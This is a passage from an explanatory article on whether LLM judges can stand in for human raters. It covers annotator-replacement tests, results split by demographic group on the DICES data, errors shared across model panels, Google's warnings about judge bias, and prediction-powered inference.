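Passing this test doesn't show that a model can reproduce disagreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical answers, the ideal judge always gives the majority vote. If a comment splits people 55 to 45, 20 ratings from such a judge would all be the same. The judge could supply gold labels for accuracy, but it would be useless for TV. For subjective questions, Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test that gives more weight to minority opinions.

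Omar and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, with a method that doesn't need the same people to rate every item. It draws three human ratings per item and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10 per cent. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35 per cent of the 201 combinations tested, or 47 per cent with the best prompt for each. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the mixed panel agreed more than the human panel. Higher agreement helps if the aim is one reliable label, but it also means that replacing a human rating with the model's masked some of the disagreement. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version of the test, in which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much.

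Omar and colleagues' results on DICES, the chatbot safety data, show another risk of replacing raters with a model. Four models passed when the test drew raters from the whole pool. When the researchers tested each of 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. A team that replaced its raters with one of those three would lose some of the differences between groups that DICES was built to measure.

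A panel of many different models may replace only a few human raters. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models to label items that 100 people had already labelled, in three tasks about what one can infer from a sentence or a short story. Measured by average squared error, the models' answer shares matched the human ones as closely as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen human labels per item would, depending on the task. For 1,000 online comments rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models matched only about 1.5 human labels per item.

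This is because the models tend to make the same errors, which averaging can't remove. On the inference tasks, Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than four human labels per item. A panel like this can't replace the 20 raters in the spread-of-opinion example. But each model gave only one label, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if asked directly what percentage of people would call a comment toxic.

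Shared errors are also a problem for accuracy. Mistakes by different people partly cancel out as a benchmark grows, but if an LLM judge favours one of the two models being compared, more items only make the wrong result look more certain. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google, in guidance from October 2026, warned that judges may overrate the output of related models. Google recommends scoring the same output several times, comparing the judge with human experts, and using at least two different models.

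For the human comparison, Google recommends measures that correct for chance agreement. If 95 per cent of a chatbot's replies are safe, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 95 per cent of the time while missing every unsafe reply. The advice to compare several models is less reassuring. Disagreement between judges reveals a problem, but Li and colleagues' models shared many errors, so judges may agree because they are making the same mistake.

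A team can also combine human and model ratings. In prediction-powered inference, a method that Li and colleagues mention, a model rates every item and people rate a random subset. The team uses the average difference between human and model ratings on the subset to correct the model's average on the full set. How many human ratings this can replace depends on how closely the two sets of scores correlate. With a correlation of 0.5, it can replace at most a quarter of them. The method corrects an average score, such as one filter's lead over another, but it can't show how people divide over a particular comment.
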